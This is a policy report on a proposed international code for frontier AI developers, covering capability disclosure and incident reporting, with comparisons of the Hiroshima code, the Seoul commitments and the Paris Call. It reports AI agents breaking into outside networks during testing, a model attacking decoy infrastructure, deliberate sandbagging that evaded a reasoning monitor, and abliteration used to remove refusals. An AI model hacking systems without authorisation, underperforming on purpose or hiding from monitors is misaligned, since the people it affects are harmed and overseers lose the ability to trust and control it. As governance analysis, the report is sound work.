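# A basic international code of conduct for AI developers: disclosing dangerous capabilities and managing incidents

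## What a basic international code would be

A basic international code of conduct for AI developers would be a short written agreement among several states and AI companies, with two core duties. Developers would disclose the dangerous capabilities of their most advanced models, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm if people misused a model or if it acted outside human control. They would also report and deal with serious incidents. The G7 group of industrial democracies already included both duties, among many others, in its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023), the Hiroshima code for short. Both also appear in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, a declaration that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brokered on 9 November 2026.

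### Frontier models and what their developers know

Such a code would apply to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, treats them as the most capable of a wider class called foundation models. Foundation models take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can support many different applications. The report's examples of frontier models from March 2025 included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's o3 from the United States, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Turbo S from China. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Because such lists are outdated within months, laws tend to define frontier models by the amount of computation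 used to train them.

Most of these models come from companies in the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists 50 "notable" models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Notable models are a wider group than frontier models. Companies made over 90% of them that year, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* chapter. American and Chinese models are also close in quality. According to Fudan University's summary of the survey, they have traded the lead since early 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 2.7% ahead of the Chinese Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. A code that left out either country's developers would miss a large part of the frontier.

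Developers know more about their models than governments do, mainly because they have the models first. A developer can test a model for months before release, run it with its protections switched off, and review records of how customers use it. A government without a special arrangement sees only what any customer sees and what the developer publishes. The main publication is the system card, which comes out with a model and reports its tests, limits and risks.

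Developers have been publishing less. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts (a measure of a model's size), dataset sizes or training time for several of their largest systems. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without training code, which Fudan University links to outsiders' difficulty in checking safety claims. Withheld training code is only loosely relevant to a safety code, since a company can keep it secret and still publish what its testers found. It matters more that developers of frontier models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI, as Stanford HAI observed, and that the public lacks information about safety practices and testing before release, according to Bommasani and colleagues. They also describe the science of AI evaluation as immature, so even developers have gaps in their knowledge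 of their own models, which may have abilities they never thought to test for.

### How a code differs from other kinds of rules

A code of conduct is a written set of duties that organisations agree to follow, usually without legal force. The G7, for example, describes the Hiroshima code as "voluntary guidance", and companies, universities and public bodies may endorse it.

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds those which ratify it. One example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. Companies are not parties to it, so its obligations apply to them only through the measures each state takes domestically. A statute is a law that a legislature passes and regulators and courts enforce, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024. A technical standard comes from a standards body and describes how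 to do something in enough detail for an auditor to check it. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems.

A company's own policy is the easiest of these texts to change, because the company can rewrite it alone. For frontier developers, the important policy is the safety framework, in which the developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it watches for, what level will make it act, and what it will then do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example.

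Soft law means rules that states or organisations agree on and expect one another to follow, but that no court will enforce as law. "Soft" refers only to legal force, so a voluntary code with a 72-hour deadline can be more precise than a binding treaty.

Soft law can become binding in several ways. States may turn it into a treaty. For example, in 1989 governments amended a voluntary UN code on pesticides to include a procedure for obtaining an importing country's informed consent to hazardous products. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 made that procedure a treaty obligation. A legislature may also copy a voluntary text into a statute, or a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

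A law can also attach consequences to a code that remains formally voluntary. Companies choose whether to sign the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding whether or not they sign. Part of the code began as company policy. According to a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the code includes the developers' safety frameworks under the name "safety and security frameworks".

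The G7 expected something similar for the Hiroshima code, and called on organisations to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Governments may not develop these approaches.

### From the Hiroshima code to the Paris Call

The G7 issued the Hiroshima code in October 2023. Days later the United Kingdom held the first of a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* recounts that governments there recognised the growing capabilities of frontier models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 60 countries signed a broad statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The columnist Parmy Olson complained in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe* that the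 statement should have turned the earlier voluntary commitments into requirements. In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies and researchers. On 21 September the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), and the Paris Call followed on 9 November.

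Incidents in 2026 gave the question higher priority. One reason the leaders gave for signing the September call was that AI systems had recently been "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* links this to disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had hacked other organisations during testing. Olson found little about safety in the statement from Macron's first gathering, in February 2025, which dwelt on economic opportunity. The signatories at his second, in November 2026, put incident reporting among their urgent tasks. They included OpenAI and Hugging Face, the software repository that OpenAI's agents had broken into.

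### The two duties in an invented case

The Hiroshima code lists eleven actions, from watermarking AI-generated content to working on the climate crisis. A basic code would consist roughly of the third action, reporting what a system can do, and the fourth, sharing information about incidents.

Suppose that in March a developer tests a new model before release and finds that it can discover unknown flaws in common office-network software and write working attacks on them without human help. In May a haulage company uses an agent (a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself) built on the model to look for weak points in the company's own network. The agent follows a connection into the network of a supplier in another country and copies the supplier's passwords.

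The duty to disclose applies in March, even though no harm has occurred. The developer would tell a named authority what the model can do, how the testers established it and how sure they are. It would also describe its safeguards against harmful use, such as refusals, filters or limits on access. It would publish a shorter account in the system card, without the details that would help an attacker.

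The duty to report and manage incidents applies in May. The authority would receive a notification within a short fixed time, before anyone knows the cause, saying which model was involved, what the agent got into, and whether it is still running. Meanwhile, the developer and the haulage company would stop the agent, warn the supplier and preserve the records. A fuller report on the causes would come later. Since the supplier is abroad, the authority would also have to alert its counterpart there.

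Each duty makes the other more useful. An authority that had the March disclosure would know in May that the break-in was well within the model's abilities, and it could warn other firms that use the model. It would also learn from the May report whether the safeguards described in March had worked.

### What a drafter has to decide

The invented case leaves much open, starting with who is bound. One way to decide this is by signature, the method the Paris Call uses. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states and ten companies as signatories, and the list remains open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government posted a day later, lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. But Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reported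 that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

The other method is to describe the developers or models that a rule covers. In the EU's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, for example, the safety sections apply only to providers of models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds of this sort "often imperfect but necessary" and want governments to be able to replace both the measure and the number when the measure stops working. Either method could miss the haulage company, which has not built a frontier model but may be the first to notice the break-in.

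The drafter then has to decide what triggers a duty. The Hiroshima code ties its transparency reports to "all new significant releases". Under that rule, the developer in the example could stay silent from March until launch, or indefinitely if it kept the model for internal use. A capability threshold, a level of danger fixed in advance, would trigger the duty when the testers made their finding, provided the parties could agree on the level, which so far they have not. The September call refers to thresholds, but the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it specifies none, and Stanciuc notes that the Paris Call lacks shared risk limits. The code would also have to define which incidents must be reported, including whether near misses count. The event in the example would have been a near miss if a firewall had kept the agent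 out of the supplier's systems.

Who should receive information depends on how much harm it could do in the wrong hands. A full description of the March finding would help a burglar just as much as the supplier's security staff. In the Government.nl text of the Paris Call, the signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of evaluations. For incidents, they mention sharing between companies and governments, among governments, and among companies. A drafter would have to say which of these routes are compulsory and who may see which information.

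Someone may also have to check that the disclosures are true and complete. Taking the developer's word is the weakest arrangement. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six American companies, including Google and Meta, agreed in a separate voluntary accord with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor whom the company picks and pays is still in a weaker position than one who answers to a public authority. Developers who signed the Paris Call promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable room to decide when it is appropriate.

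The last element of a code is the consequence of a breach. A voluntary code can provide for publicizing the breach or for excluding the company from the group and the information its members share, but fines generally require a statute. The G7 promised to develop monitoring tools for the Hiroshima code but attached no penalty to it. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the Paris Call, and the French safety group CeSIA told Stanciuc that the call lacks effective enforcement. Heavier penalties can discourage reporting if companies expect to be punished for whatever they report. Drafters can reduce this problem by setting a harsher penalty for concealing an incident than for the incident itself.

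## What the existing international texts promise

Between July 2023 and November 2026, governments and AI companies issued six texts, none legally binding, that contain parts of a basic code. In the earliest, developers promised to describe their models' capabilities, and that promise has become somewhat firmer since. Promises about incidents are much weaker. Even in the Paris Call, the closest of the six to a basic code, the signatories do little more than agree that incident reporting would be useful.

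### The White House commitments and the Hiroshima code

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, according to a White House announcement reproduced by Longterm Wiki. The companies committed to publish a report with every significant new public release, covering what the model could do, where it failed and how they had tested it for safety. The reports would include tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as the companies could responsibly publish them. The commitment covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it excluded GPT-4, the leading model at the time.

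The companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also agreed to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying rewards, but they made no promise specifically about incidents.

The G7 adopted much of this three months later. Under the third action of the Hiroshima code, developers should report publicly on "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", almost word for word what the companies had told the White House. The G7 wrote that organisations "should" do this, where the companies had written that they "commit" to it. The G7 was more specific about the contents of a report. Developers should keep it up to date and give details of the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on society, and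 the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

The phrase "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities" appears only in the fourth action, which asks developers to share information about incidents and risks "as appropriate" with other developers and public authorities. A developer could therefore describe its evaluations in general terms in the public report and keep the alarming details for a smaller audience. That division is sensible, but the G7 let each developer decide what to tell that audience.

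The G7 code covers incidents in little detail. Developers should "work towards" reporting them responsibly, while protecting intellectual property. The G7 did not define an incident, set a deadline or name an authority to receive reports. Under the second action, it encourages developers to record incidents that others report to them after a model is on the market. This would not have covered the break-ins of 2026, which happened while companies were still testing their models. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, later set up a framework for checking compliance, through which companies report on their own practices.

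### The Seoul commitments and China's developers

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 cover companies' policies more than their findings. FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*, which carries the British government's announcement, lists 16 companies that signed on the opening day of the Seoul summit. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, describing how it would measure its models' risks and which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

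This promise is stronger than a duty to disclose because it could stop a model altogether. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". Publishing a threshold also doesn't mean announcing when a model reaches it. For information about the model itself, the companies relied on the White House promise to report capabilities and limitations, which they listed among existing good practices. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information, but should then share them with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The commitments have no clause on reporting incidents.

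Of the six texts, Chinese developers have signed only the Seoul commitments. Zhipu.ai was among the 16 companies that signed at launch, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of safety commitments under a Chinese industry alliance. They promised red-teaming and openness about their models' capabilities and limitations, much as Western companies had done. So Chinese developers have accepted something like the duty to disclose, but mostly in a domestic text that gives other countries no role.

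### Two texts from September 2026

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the September call, which comes from political leaders alone. The President of the Republic of Finland published it with 22 names, two of them Finnish. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, one more than at launch. The Hindustan Times noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the launch list.

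The leaders ask companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for evaluators to judge the risks. A declaration cannot make testing mandatory, so this amounts to asking companies to bind themselves or legislatures to bind them. The leaders also ask companies to have "transparent safety protocols", but not to publish test results. They ask governments and regional organisations to strengthen transparency, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They do not ask companies to report incidents to governments, which limits what governments can share.

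The call goes further than the other five texts on an international institution. The leaders want UN members to "explore creating" one that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. The Hindustan Times reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea.

On 29 September, eight days after the call, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's replacement for the term "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign.

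The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main clauses. Each company is to do four things:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
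- have an external auditor or evaluator check it as well;
- appoint an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of them and see that the company fixes any problems.

The clause on hacking followed the companies' disclosures of break-ins during testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four at Anthropic alone. Yet the companies did not promise to report future break-ins to anyone beyond the internal team, the auditor and the board, who receive the monitors' findings. A company could discover that its model had broken into a hospital's network, repair the fault, satisfy its auditor and comply with the accord without telling the government.

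The accord is stronger on auditing because every signatory accepts an outside auditor, without the qualification "where appropriate" that weakens the same idea elsewhere. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so six companies could each pass a different audit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding. The signatories will meet regularly to work out standards, and they accept that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law eventually.

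### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

Several states and several developers signed the Paris Call, which covers both duties. The signatories make a promise, though not a legally binding one, where they "commit" or "agree" to do something, but they only state a shared opinion where they "recognize" or "acknowledge" something.

In the text on Government.nl, developers of frontier models "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". They did not qualify this part of the sentence with "as appropriate". They also did not limit it to public releases, as the companies had done at the White House in 2023, so in principle it covers a model that a company uses only internally. But the signatories did not say when disclosure is due or who should receive it. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), which relays the French presidency's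 communiqué, reports that developers undertook to inform the public, but the commitment itself does not include the word "publicly". A developer could tell only a regulator, or wait until launch day and publish a system card much like the ones it already publishes.

The same sentence contains a much weaker promise to support independent evaluation. Developers limited this support to what is appropriate and proportionate, and also added "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has no arrangement with an outside evaluator has therefore not clearly promised to make one.

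The signatories also agree to use a standardised format for the non-sensitive findings they publish, and to create a shared repository that anyone can consult. This would be new. A common format would let outsiders compare different companies' models, which is hard while each company chooses its own tests and its own way of presenting the results. The repository "could encompass" red-teaming protocols, testing tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. The signatories did not say who would run it or who would decide which findings are sensitive. A company that decided this itself could leave out its worst results.

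Developers "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting models down, and the commitment covers training and internal use. That coverage matters because the incidents of 2026 began before release. The companies promised only to have the means to shut down their systems, and they named no event that would oblige them to do so. BetaKit nevertheless described them as having committed to shut down their systems when things go wrong.

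The mechanisms also cover only operations "within their control". This leaves out copies of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The limitation matters because Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, both signatories, release such models, and Hugging Face hosts them. Developers "acknowledge", but do not promise to address, the risk that users will remove safeguards, including by abliteration, a technique that edits a model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests.

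In the commitment that sounds strictest, the signatories promise to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation by third parties. How much this demands depends on the country. Companies may already have to follow any strict standards their authorities have set, and they have nothing to comply with if there are no standards. The standards may well also differ between countries. After the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

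### What the Paris Call leaves open on incidents

The section on incidents begins with governments, researchers and developers all "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the detailed wording is weaker. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential", but nobody undertakes to build one. They "recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" so as to classify incidents in the same way and share timely information about them. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", which leaves them free to decide that it would not help. According to ABC Color's account of the French communiqué, the participants undertook to strengthen early warning and the notification of serious incidents. The opening line partly supports that reading, but the detailed wording does not.

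Aligned classification means that officials in Ottawa and Tokyo would give the same event the same category and severity. Without it, a foreign authority may not know whether it must act on an alert that night or can wait for the next monthly report, and nobody can tell whether incidents are becoming more common worldwide. The signatories did not propose a scale.

They did indicate which events they care about, mentioning serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The last phrase could cover near misses, such as an agent that tries to enter an outside network and fails. It could also cover a worrying test result, which would blur the line between reporting an incident and disclosing a capability. A drafter would have to define all three terms before anyone could rely on them.

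In the earlier example, a haulage company's agent copied a supplier's passwords. If the model's developer had signed the Paris Call, it would have promised to disclose at some point what its testers found in March, and to have a way of stopping the model. It would not have made a definite promise to tell anyone about the break-in in May. The haulage company, which had not signed, would have promised nothing.

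The one detailed promise in this section is made by governments, which "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. An incident that a company had kept to itself could come out this way, but only if an employee who knows about it is willing to come forward.

Governments were more cautious about compensation. They "recognize the need" for laws clarifying who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. ABC Color reports this, too, as a commitment by policymakers. The French communiqué has no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews.

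### Who signed the Paris Call

The Canadian and Dutch lists of signatories differ on both states and companies. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada, last updated on 9 November, lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The copy that Government.nl posted the next morning adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The Canadian copy also lists four civil-society supporters, including LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation.

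The best current count is nine states and nine companies, based on the Dutch list, which is the latest official one. The three added states are less certain than the other six. According to ABC Color, the leaders who joined Macron at the meeting came from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. With France, these are the nine states on the Dutch list, so Dutch officials may have copied a list of participants by mistake. Or the three may have signed late, since the Canadian page describes its list as "being updated". Libnanews reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part and that Takaichi argued for closer exchanges on risk assessment, but it does not mention either of them signing. Stanciuc still counted six states and ten companies on the evening of 10 November. Six states and nine companies are on both lists.

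Neither list includes the United States or China, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI and every Chinese developer are also missing. Of the six companies that signed the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris Call. Google and Meta, which also signed the accord, have promised the American government that they will hire auditors, but they have not joined the nine companies in promising other states that they will disclose what their models can do.

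The United States does sign international declarations on AI when the subject suits it. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* describes the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine other countries signed later in November to protect the supply of chips, minerals and infrastructure. One of the declaration's five planned working groups will deal with "security and resilience", which might eventually cover incidents.

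Libnanews reports that Burnham wants to put AI at the forefront of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The United States and China are both members, so this would at least bring the subject before the two governments whose developers matter most.

### What the texts share and what none contains

| Text | Date | Signatories | Disclosure clause | Incident clause | Means of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
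| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | 7 companies, later 15 | Companies publish reports on capabilities and limitations with significant public releases | None on incidents as such; companies work toward sharing information on risks | Internal and external red-teaming |
| Hiroshima code | October 2023 | Issued by the G7; organisations may endorse it | Developers should publish reports for all significant new releases | Developers should work towards reporting incidents | Companies' own reports through the OECD |
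| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at launch | Companies publish safety frameworks with thresholds, and report capabilities as good practice | None | Companies explain what part outsiders play |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission at launch; no companies | Companies should have transparent safety protocols | Governments should share reports of serious safety incidents | Independent evaluation; possibly an international institution |
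| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | President Trump and 6 companies | None | None; companies fix problems internally | Internal team, external auditor, board committee |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | 9 states and 9 companies on the latest official list | Developers commit to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Signatories recognise the value of shared classification and timely reporting | Independent evaluation where appropriate; oversight by national authorities |

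All six texts are voluntary, and all expect developers to examine their own models for serious risks and to give outsiders some part in the work. They also largely agree on which risks to look for. The Hiroshima code, the White House accord and the Paris Call all mention help with chemical or biological weapons and with cyberattacks. The G7 was already worried in 2023 about models that copy themselves, and the Paris signatories name loss of control. A drafter could take a list of risks from these texts with little dispute.

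The texts lack the provisions that would make the two duties work in practice. None sets a capability level that would trigger disclosure at every company. None defines a serious incident, sets a deadline for notification or names the authority that must be notified. No outside body can rule that a signatory has broken its commitments, and there is no penalty for breaking them. Binding laws fill some of these gaps, but only within their own territory.

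A developer can also lose out by being more careful than its rivals. OpenAI, a signatory of the Paris Call, complained about this in *People must remain in control of the future*. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and it said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The company wants developers to agree on shared capability thresholds and to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. As a start, it has published its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It considers perplexity, combined with other tests, the most promising basis for a common scale.

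## When a capability counts as dangerous

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, so a code would have to define both "severe" and "can". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, a threshold well above the harm from writing convincing scam emails.

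Whether a model can do a task depends on the conditions. A model that fails by itself may succeed with a debugger, web access and two days of running time, so a claim about capability is incomplete unless it specifies the task, the tools, the time and the skill of the person using the model.

OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm, and the harm must be on the scale described above. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it as easily using the tools of 2021 without frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped political persuasion from the framework because it did not fit. A basic code could use similar criteria to keep its list short.

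### What a dangerous capability is not

A model can have a dangerous capability without tending to use it. OpenAI planted decoys in a simulated hacking test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra, its more capable successor, never did. But in a separate experiment described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was able to attack a decoy when OpenAI instructed it to. Astra's restraint is reassuring about accidents, but an authority can infer little from it about misuse, where a person deliberately directs the model to cause harm.

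A capability also differs from the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms on 1 September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from performing some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards, so the two differ only in how easily users can reach the same capabilities. If a code required disclosure only when the remaining risk was high, a developer that trusted its own filters could choose not to report a dangerous capability. The authority would then not know what harm the model could do if the filters failed or someone stole it.

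A capability can count as dangerous without having caused harm. OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger rating before release, and Astra had no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. A model with no dangerous capability can also cause harm, for example if a mediocre agent deletes a hospital's records because someone gave it the wrong permissions. The duty to report incidents would cover that case.

### Which capabilities are on the list

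Cyberattack is the easiest of the usual domains to test, because testers can have a model attack real software in an isolated test environment. They cannot ask it to build a biological or chemical weapon, so they test parts of the work, such as fixing a failed experiment, and infer how well it could do the rest.

Thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons are even harder to set. OpenAI puts these weapons in a "research category", which it studies without a fixed threshold, because much of the relevant expertise is classified and nobody outside government can examine the whole problem. The need for fissile material and specialised equipment also limits what a model's advice could achieve. A code could leave testing in this area to governments that already have the classified knowledge.

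People could lose control of a model that has abilities such as working for long periods without direction, copying itself, resisting shutdown and deceiving the people or programs that monitor it. These abilities matter mostly in combination. In this area, OpenAI has set thresholds only for a related ability, speeding up AI research, which could make new dangers arrive faster than anyone can check for them. OpenAI classes the other abilities as research categories.

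Chinese experts recognise much the same list. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) includes loss of control, deception and self-replication among its catastrophic risks. People from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax contributed to the report, alongside European researchers. It recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance. The contributors do not speak for their employers or governments, but the report suggests that the list itself would not be the main obstacle to Chinese participation.

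### How testers measure a capability

Most testing starts with tasks that a computer can mark. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, having decided beforehand that a score above 31% would suggest dangerous ability. Astra scored 55.78%, while 36 human virologists had averaged 22.1%, though answering questions is very different from doing the laboratory work.

Scores can also overstate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw OpenAI supplied, then remembered a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

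Longer simulations test whether a model can link many steps into one operation. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the institute reported that Anthropic's model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and completed 22 steps on average. Three successes are enough to establish the ability, since an attacker can keep trying. But the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result does not show that the model could take over a well-defended company, or that it would attack anyone without instructions.

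For biology, the most direct evidence comes from trials that compare people with and without access to a model. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants spent the summer of 2025 on laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, which is no meaningful difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also be chance.

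The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It does not rule out a modest benefit, because so few people in either group finished. It also provides no evidence about experts, who need a different kind of help, or about the stronger models released since. A trial with human participants takes months to run and analyse, so the models it tested are usually out of date by the time it is published.

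Refusals can hide an ability, so testers need results with the safeguards off. On 60 questions about practical know-how relevant to biological weapons, Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure probably lies between the two, and publishing only the lower one would have been falsely reassuring. A cleaner method is to test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse. OpenAI did this for its most advanced biology tests and gave such a version to SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks.

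Testers can also miss an ability because they don't try hard enough to bring it out, which is called under-elicitation. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that work on parts of a task), but no ideas of their own. Astra built its first working attack after 29 hours, against a version that lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. A test that ended after one day would have recorded a failure. For this reason, OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

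A model might even underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it hides abilities of its own accord. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

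### Where the companies draw their lines

Developers use capability thresholds to turn such evidence into decisions. OpenAI has two levels in each domain it tracks. At "High", a model significantly increases an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. At "Critical", it creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes these thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels". This report takes them from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

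| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | CB-1: helps to make weapons that already exist | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production process with connected equipment | CB-2: can stand in for world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon | No separate level |
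| Cyberattack | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal | No threshold that required limits on Claude Mythos Preview | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
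| AI research | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Doubles the rate of AI progress | Substantially accelerates AI progress, or automates a research team's work |

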